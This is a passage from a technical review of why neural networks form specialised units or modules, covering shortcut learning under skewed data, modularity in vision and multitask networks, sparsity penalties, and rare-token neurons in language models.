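In another version, the network had to predict the sum's remainder after division by 3. The shortcut used the remainder of either the first number or the largest one. This shortcut carries no information at about r = 0.33, but at r = 0.15 it is wrong so often that it helps rule out an answer.

| Shortcut and network | r = 0.15 | r = 0.33 | r = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number; two layers, two heads | 93% | 0% | 90% |
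| First number; one layer, one head | 23% | 37% | 37% |
| Largest number; two layers, two heads | 27% | 3% | 17% |
| Largest number; one layer, one head | 27% | 7% | 50% |

Skew in either direction helped the two-layer networks, though much less when the shortcut used the largest number. With that shortcut, a one-layer network gave the best result, and Chou and Hoang have no explanation for this reversal. Skew helped in all their main tasks, but depth did not always help.

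### How a few exceptions could drive learning

In the mechanism Chou and Hoang propose, the network learns the shortcut first because it is easy and usually right. The loss on most examples then becomes small, and their gradients nearly vanish. The few examples that the shortcut gets wrong still have large gradients, so they dominate the weight updates. In response, a two-layer network has room to build a circuit for the true rule, whereas in a one-layer network the rule has to compete with the shortcut for the same weights. At r = 0.5 the shortcut never forms, so neither group of examples dominates.

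The table estimates how large this effect could be for 100 examples at r = 0.9. With two possible answers and cross-entropy loss, each example pushes on the network's output with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer.

| Probability given to the shortcut's answer | Push from the 90 | Push from the 10 | Minority's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90 × 0.5 = 45 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 10% |
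| 90% | 90 × 0.1 = 9 | 10 × 0.9 = 9 | 50% |
| 99% | 90 × 0.01 = 0.9 | 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 | 92% |

A network that can use only the shortcut should settle at 90% confidence in it. At that point, each minority example pushes the confidence down nine times as hard as each majority example pushes it up, but there are nine times as many majority examples, so the effects cancel. If the confidence rose further, the minority's total effect would be stronger and would lower it again.

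Chou and Hoang measured this ratio by comparing the size of the gradient on each group. At r = 0.9, it averaged 8.8 in one-layer networks with one head and 10.6 in those with two, close to the expected 9. In two-layer networks with two heads, it averaged 16.8. After weighting by the number of examples in each group, the minority's share of the total gradient size is 168/(168 + 90), or about 65%. In two-layer networks with one head, the average was 26.7, but a few extreme runs raised it, and the median was 12.1. At r = 0.5, the ratio for two layers and two heads was 0.99.

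The minority therefore did dominate in the two-layer networks, although by less than it would have if the majority's gradients had vanished. But we would also expect a ratio above 9 in any network that is moving away from the shortcut, whatever started the change. Chou and Hoang suggest that the reorganisation of the circuits weakens the majority's gradients further. They did not alter the gradients to see whether the success rate changed, so the high ratio could be a cause of the reorganisation or a result of it. They also measured the gradients on separate test examples. If a network has memorised the exceptions in its training data, those exceptions no longer change its weights, and the measured ratio overstates their influence.

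The three-class results fit this mechanism less well. At r = 0.15, a network that has learned only the shortcut can at best assign 42.5% probability to each of the two other answers. Its loss on the majority examples is −ln 0.425 = 0.86, compared with 1.10 for guessing. The gradients from these examples are therefore far from zero, yet 93% of the networks with two layers and two heads succeeded when the shortcut used the first number.

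### Why other experiments found the opposite

Earlier research mostly treats vanishing gradients as the reason networks fail to learn the true rule. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes the usual view that once the shortcut fits the majority, little gradient is left to push the network towards the true features, and it overfits the remaining examples. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues add that memorising the exceptions can reduce the loss to zero, after which training no longer pushes the network to learn a general rule. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives an example in which a small shift in the data lets a network separate two classes along one axis, after which it ignores the other. The easy feature works for every point in that example, so there are no exceptions to learn from.

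The calculation for r = 0.9 supports this view as well. The true rule is right for both groups, so both push the network towards it. Their combined push is 50 at the start but only 18 once the shortcut is in place. The minority's share of the push rises while the total falls. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, derive the general formula, in which learning the shortcut reduces the push towards the rule to

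4r(1 − r)

of its original strength. This is 0.84 at r = 0.7, 0.36 at r = 0.9 and 0.04 at r = 0.99.

Their experiments agree with the formula. They trained small feedforward networks to compute the parity of one set of binary inputs, meaning whether the number of inputs with a given value is odd or even. The shortcut was the parity of a smaller, separate set. Stronger skew delayed learning of the rule, slightly up to a threshold and sharply beyond it, but the networks eventually learned the rule even at r = 0.99. Part of the delay may come from the optimiser, which was plain gradient descent. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that networks learned the true rule better on this kind of data with Adam than with the plain gradient descent that Qiu and colleagues used.

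Shortcuts can also hinder learning in transformers. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained small transformers to find the parity of an unknown half of a set of binary inputs. The models reliably learned this for 16 inputs from 8,000 examples. When the data also contained five weak shortcuts, each correct on 60% of examples, they usually failed with only 10 inputs, despite training for ten times as long. The extra inputs that carried the shortcuts may have added to the difficulty.

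Skew helped in Chou and Hoang's experiment, possibly because their shortcut shares a step with the true rule. Both require the network to distinguish odd numbers from even ones. When r = 0.5, the largest number alone doesn't help predict the answer, so training does little to teach the network this step until it can combine all five numbers. In the other two studies, the shortcut uses separate inputs, and learning it doesn't teach the network any part of the rule.

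Chou and Hoang's measurements are consistent with this explanation. They measured the correlation between an attention head's output and whether a number was odd or even, which could be at most 0.867. In the successful networks with two layers and two heads at r = 0.9, the correlation was already 0.80 when the shortcut was strongest, compared with 0.29 at r = 0.5. One-layer networks at r = 0.9 reached 0.74 and still failed, so distinguishing odd from even numbers is not enough. The explanation also fits the three-class results, since skew in either direction encourages the network to learn remainders. Using a shortcut based on a separate symbol, unrelated to the numbers, would test the explanation directly.

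A strong early pattern might also help regardless of its content. In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) show that networks can learn parity faster from a small, repeated dataset than from a large one. They attribute this to chance patterns in the small dataset, which make the output layer grow sooner, so the first layer learns faster. A small dataset with random labels gave a similar benefit. A shortcut could affect the layers' growth in the same way, but Chou and Hoang did not test this.

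A related proof in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2025) shows that randomly shifting how often each input takes each value makes parity much easier to learn. It applies less directly to the first-number shortcut for odd and even sums, which is right exactly when the other four numbers have an even sum. If the numbers are drawn uniformly, raising r makes that even sum more common without changing how likely each number is to be odd.

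### Heads that serve both groups

Chou and Hoang also examined whether the networks handled the majority and the minority with different attention heads. They called a head shared if it met four conditions:

- Replacing its output with zeros lowered accuracy on examples where the shortcut is right.
- The same ablation lowered accuracy on examples where the shortcut is wrong.
- Copying its activity from the first group into runs on the second had a positive effect.
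- Copying its activity in the other direction also had a positive effect.

On average, 96% to 100% of a two-layer network's heads were shared at the last check before it first reached 100%. By the end of training, the average had fallen to 63% to 67%, as some networks lost the rule.

This result is evidence against separate circuits for the two groups, but the test is lenient because it counts any positive effect, however small. A head whose removal lowers performance by 10 points on the majority and 0.1 on the minority would pass the ablation conditions, even though its specialisation score is (10 − 0.1)/(10 + 0.1) = 0.98. Having a shared head also doesn't guarantee that a network learns the rule. Under a stricter version of the test that required a larger patching effect, 23 of the 30 networks with two layers and two heads developed a shared head at r = 0.5, and none of them learned the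 rule.

At r = 0.9, one-layer networks with one head ended up putting 99% of their attention on the largest number. Networks with two layers and two heads put 62% there if they failed and 22% if they succeeded. The successful networks therefore seem to have largely replaced the shortcut, rather than keeping it for most examples and adding a separate circuit for the exceptions, which would have been a modular solution. Chou and Hoang did not test whether reducing this attention directly would lead a network to learn the rule.

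The heads may have divided the work temporarily earlier in training. At r = 0.9, the first shared head under the stricter version appeared at epoch 960 on average in two-layer networks with two heads per layer, and at epoch 3,226 in those with one. Chou and Hoang suggest that one head learned the shortcut, which left the other free to learn the rule. If so, this early separation helped the network reach a solution with shared heads.

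### Shortcuts with their own parts

Qiu and colleagues did find lasting separation. One group of units put most of its weight on the shortcut's inputs, and another gradually came to rely on the inputs for the true rule. At high values of r, the shortcut units remained after the network had learned the rule, but they faded when r was about 0.6. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data reduced the network's reliance on the shortcut units and improved its use of the rule, so the two groups' functions were at least partly separable.

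Skew produced this separation only in a limited sense, because at r = 0.5 the shortcut is useless and the network has no second function to separate from the rule. The task also favours separation, because the shortcut and the rule share no inputs. Chou and Hoang's task has neither separate inputs nor separate answers.

A shortcut can also have its own attention heads in a pretrained language model. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative after inserting one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. The names appeared in about 0.3% of the training reviews. Putting a name into a review of the opposite sentiment then lowered accuracy by an average of 33 percentage points.

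Patching traced the effect mainly to a few heads in the later layers, which read information about the name that the first feed-forward layer supplied. Copying this circuit's activity into runs on reviews with neutral names reproduced 57% to 69% of the change in accuracy. Disabling the heads greatly weakened the shortcut but had little effect on the rest of the classification. The shortcut acquired these specialised heads even though the two labels were equally common and very few training examples allowed it.

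## Specialisation without imposed imbalance

If networks specialise on balanced data, imbalance isn't necessary for specialisation. As described earlier, some copying networks specialised on the even schedule, and image classifiers trained on ten equally common classes had class-specific weights, identified using weight masks. Studies of vision and of networks that learn many small tasks provide more examples.

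Most of these studies were not about data proportions, so it helps to check what was balanced in each. A dataset can have equal numbers of examples per task, per class or per kind of image, but rarely all three at once.

### Faces and objects in one network

The human brain has areas that respond much more to faces than to other things. To find out why, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on faces, objects or both (*Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, 2022).

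Even if both tasks have the same number of images, the data is uneven in another way, because the face task is to identify individual people, while the object task is to identify kinds of object. If half of the images show faces and the other half are split evenly among 400 kinds of object, faces are 400 times as common as any one kind of object.

The networks trained only on faces or only on objects were poor at recognising the other category, so the two tasks seem to need different features. Networks that learned both tasks developed largely separate systems for them, although their design reserved no part for either task. Ablating the units that mattered most for one task harmed that task more than the other.

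The researchers also found varying degrees of separation between other visual categories when a network learned them together. The categories differ in how they look, how finely the task divides them and how common they are, so it is hard to say which of these differences matters.

### Specialised units without labels

A network can develop units for faces even if it is never trained to recognise them. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained a convolutional network on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, without using the category labels. The study focused on faces, bodies, scenes and written words. ImageNet has no categories for any of these, and it contains relatively few letters and words, so the data was not evenly spread across the four subjects.

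Contrastive learning trained the network to produce similar outputs for altered versions of the same photograph and different outputs for different photographs. The researchers then looked for selective units, which responded significantly more to one of the four kinds of image than to the rest. In one of the last layers, 35.7% of the units were selective. In an untrained network, 14.6% of the units were selective, but their selectivity was weaker and did not carry over to a second set of test images.

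To test what the selective units did, Prince and colleagues added a simple readout that classified photographs into the 1,000 categories. They then zeroed all the units selective for one kind of image and recorded how much accuracy fell for each category. They counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's five best guesses, which was the case for 61.5% of photographs before any units were zeroed.

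Each group of units has a list of 1,000 changes in accuracy, one for each category. If all four groups had the same function, the lists would be strongly correlated. The average correlation between them was 0.02, and the correlation between the lists for face units and scene units was −0.21. For the ten categories that depended most on the face units, accuracy fell by an average of 53.2 percentage points without those units, but rose by 2.4 points without the scene units. The researchers chose the ten categories using one set of photographs and measured the changes in accuracy on another. They found similar patterns for the other groups, so the dissociation holds in more than one direction.

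The researchers chose the four groups so that no unit belonged to two of them, which makes it more likely that removing each group has a different effect. But removing random groups of the same size did not harm some categories much more than others, so the dissociation depends on grouping units with similar preferences. Silencing the face units in the earlier layers also weakened a later layer's response to faces more than its response to other images, so the selective units seem to form connected routes through the network.

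The names of the groups are less reliable than the dissociation. Without the word units, the network had the most trouble recognising insects and objects such as padlocks and wallets. Prince and colleagues suggest that this could be because ImageNet contains few words, or that experience with thin-lined objects such as insects might prepare a visual system for letters. In either case, a unit that responds strongly to words in a test may have learned its preference from something else. The same applies to the face units, whose removal particularly impaired recognition of several dog breeds.

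Selective units also appeared when the researchers used a different contrastive method, though with fewer body units, and when they trained the network to name the 1,000 categories. They did not vary the proportions of faces, bodies, scenes and words in the training data, so their results don't show how the frequency of each affects the size or separateness of its group of units.

### Specialised performance from a one-sided diet

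In psychology, "specialised" often describes performance. People usually recognise faces from their own ethnic group better than faces from other groups, and upright faces better than upside-down ones. In *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026) tested whether training alone could produce these effects in networks.

Each network's training set had the same number of photographs of every person, but all the people were White adults. The researchers trained 1,224 networks, varying the number of people from 2 to 1,000 and the number of photographs of each from 1 to 300. This changed how much experience the networks had with one group, but never the ratio between groups.

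Each network then had to judge whether two new photographs showed the same person. Its score was the probability that it would rate a random pair of photographs of the same person as more alike than a random pair of different people. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect performance gives 1. The table shows the average advantage in this score for one type of face over another.

| Training images | White over Asian faces | Adult over infant faces | Upright over inverted, White faces | Upright over inverted, Asian faces |
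|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 10–99 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 100–999 | 0.088 | 0.038 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| 1,000–9,999 | 0.164 | 0.124 | 0.089 | 0.047 |
| 10,000–99,999 | 0.175 | 0.191 | 0.180 | 0.151 |

The gaps grew mainly because the networks improved a great deal on upright faces like those in their training data, and much less on other faces. This is clear evidence that imbalanced training data leads to uneven performance, but it is little evidence about circuits. A single circuit that handles every face will produce the same gaps if its features suit the faces in the training set. The researchers measured only performance and did not ablate any part of the networks.

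The last column even suggests that the networks used shared parts. They were trained without any Asian faces, yet they became much better at recognising upright Asian faces than inverted ones. The simplest explanation is that the features they had learned from upright White faces also processed the Asian faces, though less accurately.

Guy and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Akbari and Dobs trained networks on both Asian and White faces. Adding the missing group greatly reduced the difference in performance and led the networks to develop a more integrated representation of the two groups. Similarly, a network can apply what it has learned from one language to a copy of that language.

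### Clusters in networks that learn 20 tasks

It is hard to isolate the cause of specialisation in networks trained on photographs, because visual categories differ in many ways. Researchers have more control with small artificial tasks. In one set of experiments, neuroscientists trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 20 tasks based on those used with laboratory animals. The tasks included responding towards a stimulus, responding away from it, choosing the stronger of two stimuli and comparing stimuli separated by a delay.

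An input specified which task to perform, and the tasks came in random order throughout training, so the network never trained on one task alone. But some of the underlying computations were more common than others. For example, ten of the 20 tasks required a decision between stimuli, while only three required a response in the opposite direction.

The researchers measured how much each unit's activity varied from one stimulus to another within each task. In their main example, the units formed about 15 clusters, each active in a different subset of tasks. They then removed one cluster at a time and found that one was specialised for responding away from the stimulus, and that two others were each specialised for decisions based on a different type of stimulus. Another cluster contributed to decisions both with and without a delay.

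These clusters mostly correspond to computations that several tasks share. Tasks that need the same computation use the same cluster, and each task can use several clusters. Random mixing therefore produced specialised units without giving every task its own circuit.

To see what the clusters depend on, the researchers trained 256 networks, one for each combination of four activation functions, two architectures, two types of initial weights, four penalties on the weights and four penalties on activity. Among the networks that learned all the tasks, the number of clusters ranged from 2 to 30, the minimum and maximum the clustering method allowed.

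The activation function had by far the largest effect. More than 80% of networks with ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, had over five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh, or with a version of tanh that can't go below zero, had only two. The important difference may be saturation, because tanh levels off while the output of ReLU and softplus can keep growing. The researchers did not find out why saturation would matter.

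However, the number of clusters is measured on single units, and the modules in Saha and colleagues' tanh networks were visible only after a rotation. The activation function therefore partly determines whether modules line up with units. It may also affect how separable the tasks are, since the softplus networks in that study were more modular than the tanh networks even after rotation.

The researchers also trained networks on several tasks one after another, using a method that protects what the network has already learned. The resulting representations were very different from those produced by randomly mixing the tasks. More units responded in several tasks, so learning tasks at different times did not make the units more specialised here. But the protective method restricts how the weights can change, so the result may not apply to ordinary training on a changing mixture of tasks.

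### When context requires separate units

Tasks that share inputs but need different answers can lead a network to divide its units among them. For example, a shopper might want ripe fruit to eat today but unripe fruit to keep for later. Let x be 1 for ripe fruit and −1 for unripe fruit, and let c be 1 for today and −1 for later. The shopper should buy the fruit if x and c match, so the right answer is y = cx, where 1 means buy and −1 means leave.

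No weighted sum of x and c gives the right answer in all four cases. But two ReLU units can do it:

unit 1 = ReLU(x + c)

unit 2 = ReLU(−x − c)

y = unit 1 + unit 2 − 1

Unit 1 is active only for ripe fruit today, and unit 2 only for unripe fruit for later. If either fires, its output is 2 and y is 1; otherwise y is −1. Removing unit 1 causes mistakes only when buying for today, and removing unit 2 only when buying for later. This solution has separate units for the two contexts, and it works just as well if all four cases are equally common.

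In *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2024) studied when networks find solutions of this kind. Their experiments used the same stimuli and the same number of tasks in both contexts. Each stimulus had three task-relevant features and four irrelevant ones, all binary. Each task was a random way of sorting the stimuli into two groups.

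They distinguish three possible results. Explicitly modular networks have a group of units for each context, which Saha and colleagues call unit-level modularity. Implicitly modular networks have only orthogonal modularity, and unstructured networks have neither kind.

The researchers varied how the input represented the features. At one extreme, each feature had its own dimension, as x and c do in the example, so the input was low-dimensional. At the other extreme, each dimension stood for a combination of features, such as "green square", and the input was high-dimensional. They also varied the number of tasks per context.

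Networks with low-dimensional inputs tended to become explicitly modular. For example, a network that learned one task per context developed separate groups of units for the two contexts. Networks with high-dimensional inputs became either implicitly modular or unstructured, depending on the number of tasks. Clustering the input units by average activity produced only one group at every setting, so the modules in the trained networks were not already present in the input.

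The number of input dimensions matters because a high-dimensional input may already contain the combinations the network needs. If one input dimension stands for "ripe, today" and another for "unripe, later", a weighted sum can give the right answer, and the network does not need to form groups of units for each context. With low-dimensional input, the hidden layer has to create these combinations itself.

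The researchers identified explicit modules from when units were active. This is usually weaker evidence than ablation, but it is more convincing than usual here because a unit that outputs zero in one context contributes nothing to the answer there, so removing it can't do any harm in that context.

A later version of the work, *When and why modular representations emerge* (Johnston and Fusi, 2026), states more generally that separate groups of units support complex behaviour only when the input is low-dimensional, and that this requires no restriction on the wiring. This makes it less likely that a conflict between tasks is enough by itself to produce separate groups. The two copying tasks also conflict, but networks trained evenly on them usually used a shared pathway for both. However, a copying network has to work out its context from examples, so the experiments differ in more than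 the number of input dimensions.

Modularity would not help with every kind of later training. In the 2024 experiments, modular networks learned new contexts faster than unstructured networks when those contexts resembled the old ones, but more slowly when they were unrelated.

### Scarce units and scarce connections

Béna and Goodman's earlier work showed that dividing a network's wiring in two does not guarantee that the two parts will specialise. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025), they varied the network and its data more systematically to find out what else specialisation requires.

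The network consisted of two groups of recurrent units with few connections between them. Its input was two handwritten digits. If both were odd or both were even, it had to output one of them, and otherwise the other. Each group could specialise by recognising one digit and signalling to the other group only whether that digit was odd or even.

The task is slightly unbalanced, though it looks symmetrical, because the right answer matches both digits when they are the same. If all digits are equally common and independent, this happens in 10% of examples, so the answer matches one digit 60% of the time and the other 50%. The researchers corrected this by making the network report both digits, in an order that depends on whether they have the same parity. Every example then required each digit exactly once.

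To measure specialisation, they trained a separate classifier to recognise each digit from the activity of one group of units. After rescaling the accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect recognition scores 1, they calculated

F₁ = (group 1's score on digit 1) − (group 1's score on digit 2)

F₂ = (group 2's score on digit 1) − (group 2's score on digit 2)

specialisation = |F₁ − F₂|/2

If each group scores 0.9 on its own digit and 0.5 on the other, F₁ is 0.4, F₂ is −0.4 and the specialisation is 0.4. Two other measures, based on ablation and on correlations in activity, gave similar results.

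In the first experiment, the groups had 25 units each and received one digit each, an arrangement that should favour specialisation. The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that existed. For this network, graph modularity is

Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p))

and it can't exceed 0.5. Even when Q was above 0.4, specialisation was weak. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to p = 0.11, or about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction. As in the earlier work, it became strong only when almost no connections were left.

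The researchers then varied how often the two digits were the same, which changes the correlation between them but can leave all ten digits equally common. When the two digits usually matched, the groups did not specialise, because recognising one digit mostly revealed the other. Specialisation was stronger when each group received letters from a different set. Béna and Goodman conclude that specialisation requires meaningfully separable input features.

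Smaller groups and fewer connections both encouraged specialisation, but which mattered more depended on the inputs. The number of connections had the largest effect when each group received only its own digit, since a group could then get information about the other digit only through these connections. When both groups received both digits, group size mattered most, and the groups specialised once a group was too small to recognise both digits by itself.

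Scarcity should favour separation only if the network can still fit both tasks in separate places. In Béna and Goodman's network, one group may be too small for both digits while the two groups together have enough room, so dividing the work solves the problem. The superposition experiments seem to contradict this because networks short of dimensions made features overlap, but in those experiments the whole layer is too small, with no spare part to take over some of the features.

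The groups also specialised more when they shared an output than when each had its own and the more confident output determined the answer. With separate outputs, one group often learned to recognise both digits and determined every answer. A narrow layer before the output increased specialisation, perhaps because it left more of the processing to the groups.

Specialisation also changed while the network processed a single example. If the groups had many connections, specialisation dropped as soon as they began to communicate. When the digits appeared at different times, both groups first specialised in whichever digit was visible, then moved towards their own digits once both digits had appeared. A measurement taken at one moment can therefore mislead us about how the network divides its work.

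### A penalty that removes weak connections

Scarcity can also come from the training objective. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units to perform five calculations on two binary numbers, a and b:

a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b)

The data was perfectly balanced across tasks. Every example included the correct answers to all five calculations, and each calculation had the same weight in the loss. The network learned them all together from the start, but had a separate output for each.

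The researchers added a penalty on the size of the weights and varied its strength and form. The default was an L1 penalty, proportional to |w| for each weight w. Ordinary weight decay corresponds to an L2 penalty, proportional to w². For example, if a weight would have the value s without a penalty, minimising ½(w − s)² + 0.2|w| reduces it from 1 to 0.8, or from 0.1 to exactly 0. With 0.1w² as the penalty, the results are 0.83 and 0.083. The L1 penalty therefore removes weak connections, including those that let one task's units slightly influence another task, while the L2 penalty only shrinks them.

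Shi and colleagues measured or estimated how much silencing each weight on its own changed each output, to see which weights mattered for which calculation. They combined the results into a modularity score for each hidden layer's weights. The score rises as the important weights become more specific to one calculation.

After 5,000 epochs without a penalty, the median scores were 0.28 in the first layer, 0.38 in the second and 0.28 in the third. An L1 penalty raised the third layer's score to 0.48 at strength 1, 0.88 at strength 5 and 0.87 at strength 10. The second layer's score rose less, and the first layer remained only weakly specialised. An L2 penalty of strength 5 produced lower scores in the later layers than an L1 penalty of the same strength.

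The specialisation also developed gradually. At strength 5, the third layer's score was 0.52 after 1,000 epochs. Comparing networks early in training could therefore miss separation that appears later.

In another test, the researchers kept only the weights that mattered most for one calculation and removed the rest. The network could still do that calculation but became worse at the others. This is limited evidence of separate circuits, because the test also removed weights leading to the outputs. A weight that leads only to the output for ab can't affect the answer for a + b, so keeping only the weights for a + b always removes it. Performance on ab would then suffer even if both calculations used the same hidden units. The layer-by-layer scores are better evidence of separation inside the network.

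The researchers also found weights specific to each calculation in a small transformer, and in networks that learned logical rules or arithmetic with pictures of digits. These networks still had separate outputs for each task, unlike the copying networks. Language models also lack separate outputs, since they use the same set of output tokens for everything.

The effect of the L1 penalty is harder to reconcile with the 20-task experiments, where penalties of the same type hardly affected the number of clusters. The penalties may have been too weak there, since their strengths aren't comparable across the two experiments. The measures also differ, and a penalty can make weights more specific to one task without changing how many clusters the units form.

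### Giving one task five times the weight

Shi and colleagues also tested a form of imbalance. They kept the training examples the same and the L1 penalty at strength 5, but gave one calculation five times the weight of each of the others in the loss, or five ninths of the total weight. For the average gradient, this is like showing the network five times as many answers to that calculation.

| Calculation with extra weight | Accuracy on that calculation | Average accuracy on the others |
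|---|---|---|
| a + b | Fell | Fell |
| ab | Rose | Rose |
| a² | Rose | Fell |
| b² | Rose | Fell |
| a(a + b) | Rose | Rose |

The researchers then tested the weights selected for each calculation on that calculation and on the other four. The difference in performance was about 0.16 to 0.19 when ab or a(a + b) had the extra weight, and much smaller when a² or b² did. So the networks with extra weight on a² or b² were less specialised, even though only they improved on one task at the expense of the others.

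Giving one calculation extra weight did not consistently enlarge its share of the network or shrink the shares of the others. Shi and colleagues conclude that prioritising a task is not a direct way to create more isolated modules. The skew stayed constant and every example included every task, so this result doesn't apply to schedules that change during training. It does show that the effect of constant skew can depend on which task is favoured.

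### Tested and inferred conditions

The experiments support some of these explanations better than others. Researchers directly changed each condition in the table and measured the result.

| Condition | Source | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Separable inputs | Béna and Goodman | Specialisation disappeared when the two digits usually matched |
| Limited resources | Béna and Goodman | Smaller groups and fewer connections increased specialisation |
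| Low-dimensional input | Johnston and Fusi | Contexts had separate units mainly with this kind of input |
| Sparsity | Shi and colleagues | A stronger L1 penalty made weights in later layers more specific to one task |
| Activation function | The 20-task experiments | ReLU and softplus usually produced many clusters, tanh only two |
| Initial weights | Flesch and colleagues | Small initial weights led to separate units for each task |

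Even the evidence for these conditions comes from small networks, and most of it concerns single units or weights. The conditions may also depend on one another. For example, scarce connections had the most effect when each group of units had its own input, and an L1 penalty might do less if the tasks had to share their outputs.

The evidence about conflict between tasks is less direct. Tasks plausibly separate when they require different answers to the same input, and the fruit example shows how this can happen. But Johnston and Fusi mainly varied the inputs and the number of tasks, and all their networks had to respond differently in different contexts. For comparison, they cite earlier networks that learned tasks without a context and organised their activity by stimulus features. The vision experiments also suggest that tasks separate when they need different features, but faces and objects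 differ in many other ways.

Researchers could test this directly in the fruit example. If the shopper wanted ripe fruit on both occasions, the network could ignore the context. Researchers could start with that case and gradually increase the share of stimuli for which the two contexts require different answers, while keeping the inputs, outputs and amount of data per context the same.

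## Specialised units for rare material in trained models

Large language models are all trained on ordinary text, which is very imbalanced. If imbalance tends to make networks handle rare material separately, these models should contain units that matter mainly for rare words or small languages. Researchers have found such units, but most of the studies examined finished models without varying the training data, so something other than the imbalance may have produced the units.

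### Units with a large influence on rare words

Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, looked for units specialised for rare tokens in the GPT-2 and Pythia families of language models. They ranked tokens by frequency in the training text or, for GPT-2, in a public imitation of it. They discarded the very rarest tokens, which behaved erratically, and called a token rare if it was in the bottom 15% of the ranking. All tokens above that line counted as common, including many fairly unusual ones.

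They then replaced the output of one unit at a time with its average, using only the last feed-forward layer, and calculated

influence of a unit = average of |loss before − loss after| on rare tokens

This measure ignores the direction of the change, so a unit scores highly whether it helps the model predict rare words or holds them back. When the researchers ranked the units by influence, much of the ranking followed a power law:

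influence ≈ C / rank^κ

where C and κ are constants. If κ were 1, the tenth unit would have a tenth of the influence of the first. About 1% of the units, at the top of the ranking, had more influence than this pattern predicts, and Liu and colleagues call them rare-token neurons. Most units had almost no influence. The same ranking for common tokens had no such group at the top.

In an earlier paper, *Emergent Specialization* (2025), the same researchers counted correctly spelled English words in the bottom half of the frequency ranking as rare. By this definition, 1.7% of the units in the last layer of Pythia-410M belonged to the top group. The group was absent early in training and became more distinct as training went on.

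These rankings are only indirect evidence of specialisation, because they don't compare each unit's effect on rare tokens with its effect on common ones. A model also gives rare tokens low probabilities, so its loss on them is high and has more room to change. Both papers build on earlier work that found units that raise or lower tokens' scores according to their frequency. A unit that makes all rare tokens slightly more likely would have a large influence in these tests without containing information about any particular token.

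### Are the rare-token units a module?

Liu and colleagues consider two ways a model could organise these units. The units could form distinct clusters with their own attention routes, or they could work together while scattered through a layer that handles all tokens. The researchers call the second arrangement distributed specialisation and conclude that it fits their results better.

To test whether the units work together, they counted how many directions are needed to capture 95% of the variation in a group's activity. A hundred independent, equally variable units would need 95. In Pythia-2.8B, the rare-token units needed 72 directions per 100 units, compared with 89 for random units. In the other four models, the rare-token units needed 74 to 81 and the random units 82 to 90. The coordination is consistent across the five models, but not strong. In the earlier paper, the average correlation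 between two rare-token units of the same type was at most 0.052, so one unit's activity accounts for less than 0.3% of the variation in another's.

To look for clusters, Liu and colleagues linked the units in a graph according to how much the activity of one reveals about another, and calculated the graph's modularity, Q. It was 0.27 to 0.39 for the rare-token units and 0.15 to 0.19 for equally large groups of random units. They take the results as evidence against clustering because the difference was statistically significant only in Pythia-2.8B. But Q was at least 1.5 times as high for the rare-token units in all five models, so the evidence against clustering is weak.

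This test also has a more basic problem, because the graph contained only the rare-token units. Q therefore measures whether those units split into subgroups, not whether they form a group apart from the rest of the layer. If they formed a single perfect module, all equally linked to one another, Q would be 0.

Attention patterns for rare and common tokens were very similar (correlation 0.89). Removing an influential attention head from the last two layers changed the activity of the rare-token units no more than removing a random head did. These results suggest that the units receive their information through the same routes as the rest of the layer.

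This conclusion applies only to the last feed-forward layer, the only layer Liu and colleagues searched for rare-token units. Separation may be least likely in that layer, since the model has to express every prediction as scores for the same vocabulary. The model could still process rare words separately in earlier layers, for example when it reassembles them from fragments.

### Photographs that break the usual pattern

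Rare examples may have their own units because the network memorises them. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with image classifiers. Its main dataset, Waterbirds, shows most land birds against land and most water birds against water, so a classifier can use the background as a shortcut for identifying the bird. The minority groups are land birds on water and water birds on land.

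The researchers trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and then set a few of its channels to zero (each channel consists of units that apply the same filter across the image). They chose the channels with the largest weights or the largest gradients for a given group. The table shows the network's original accuracy, followed by the change in training accuracy, in percentage points, after removing the channels with the largest weights.

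| Group | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | 1 channel | 3 channels | 10 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 97.3% | 97.0% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Land birds on water | 47.8% | 35.7% | 4.9 | 1.6 | 20.0 |
| Water birds on land | 69.6% | 57.0% | 3.6 | 10.7 | 9.1 |
| Water birds on water | 97.6% | 96.3% | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Zeroing channels affected the minority groups more in every case. Giving the channels new random weights had a similar effect, while adding a little noise to the existing weights usually had a smaller one. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, zeroing one channel changed training accuracy by 10.2 points for the minority group and by 0.3 to 4.9 points for the other groups.

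You et al. conclude that the network as a whole learns the majority, while a few units memorise the minority. Removing three channels changed accuracy on water birds on land by 10.7 points for training photographs but by only 0.3 points for test photographs. This difference counts against a simpler explanation, that the network is less sure about minority photographs, so any disturbance changes more of its answers on them. If that were the cause, new minority photographs should be just as easy to disturb.

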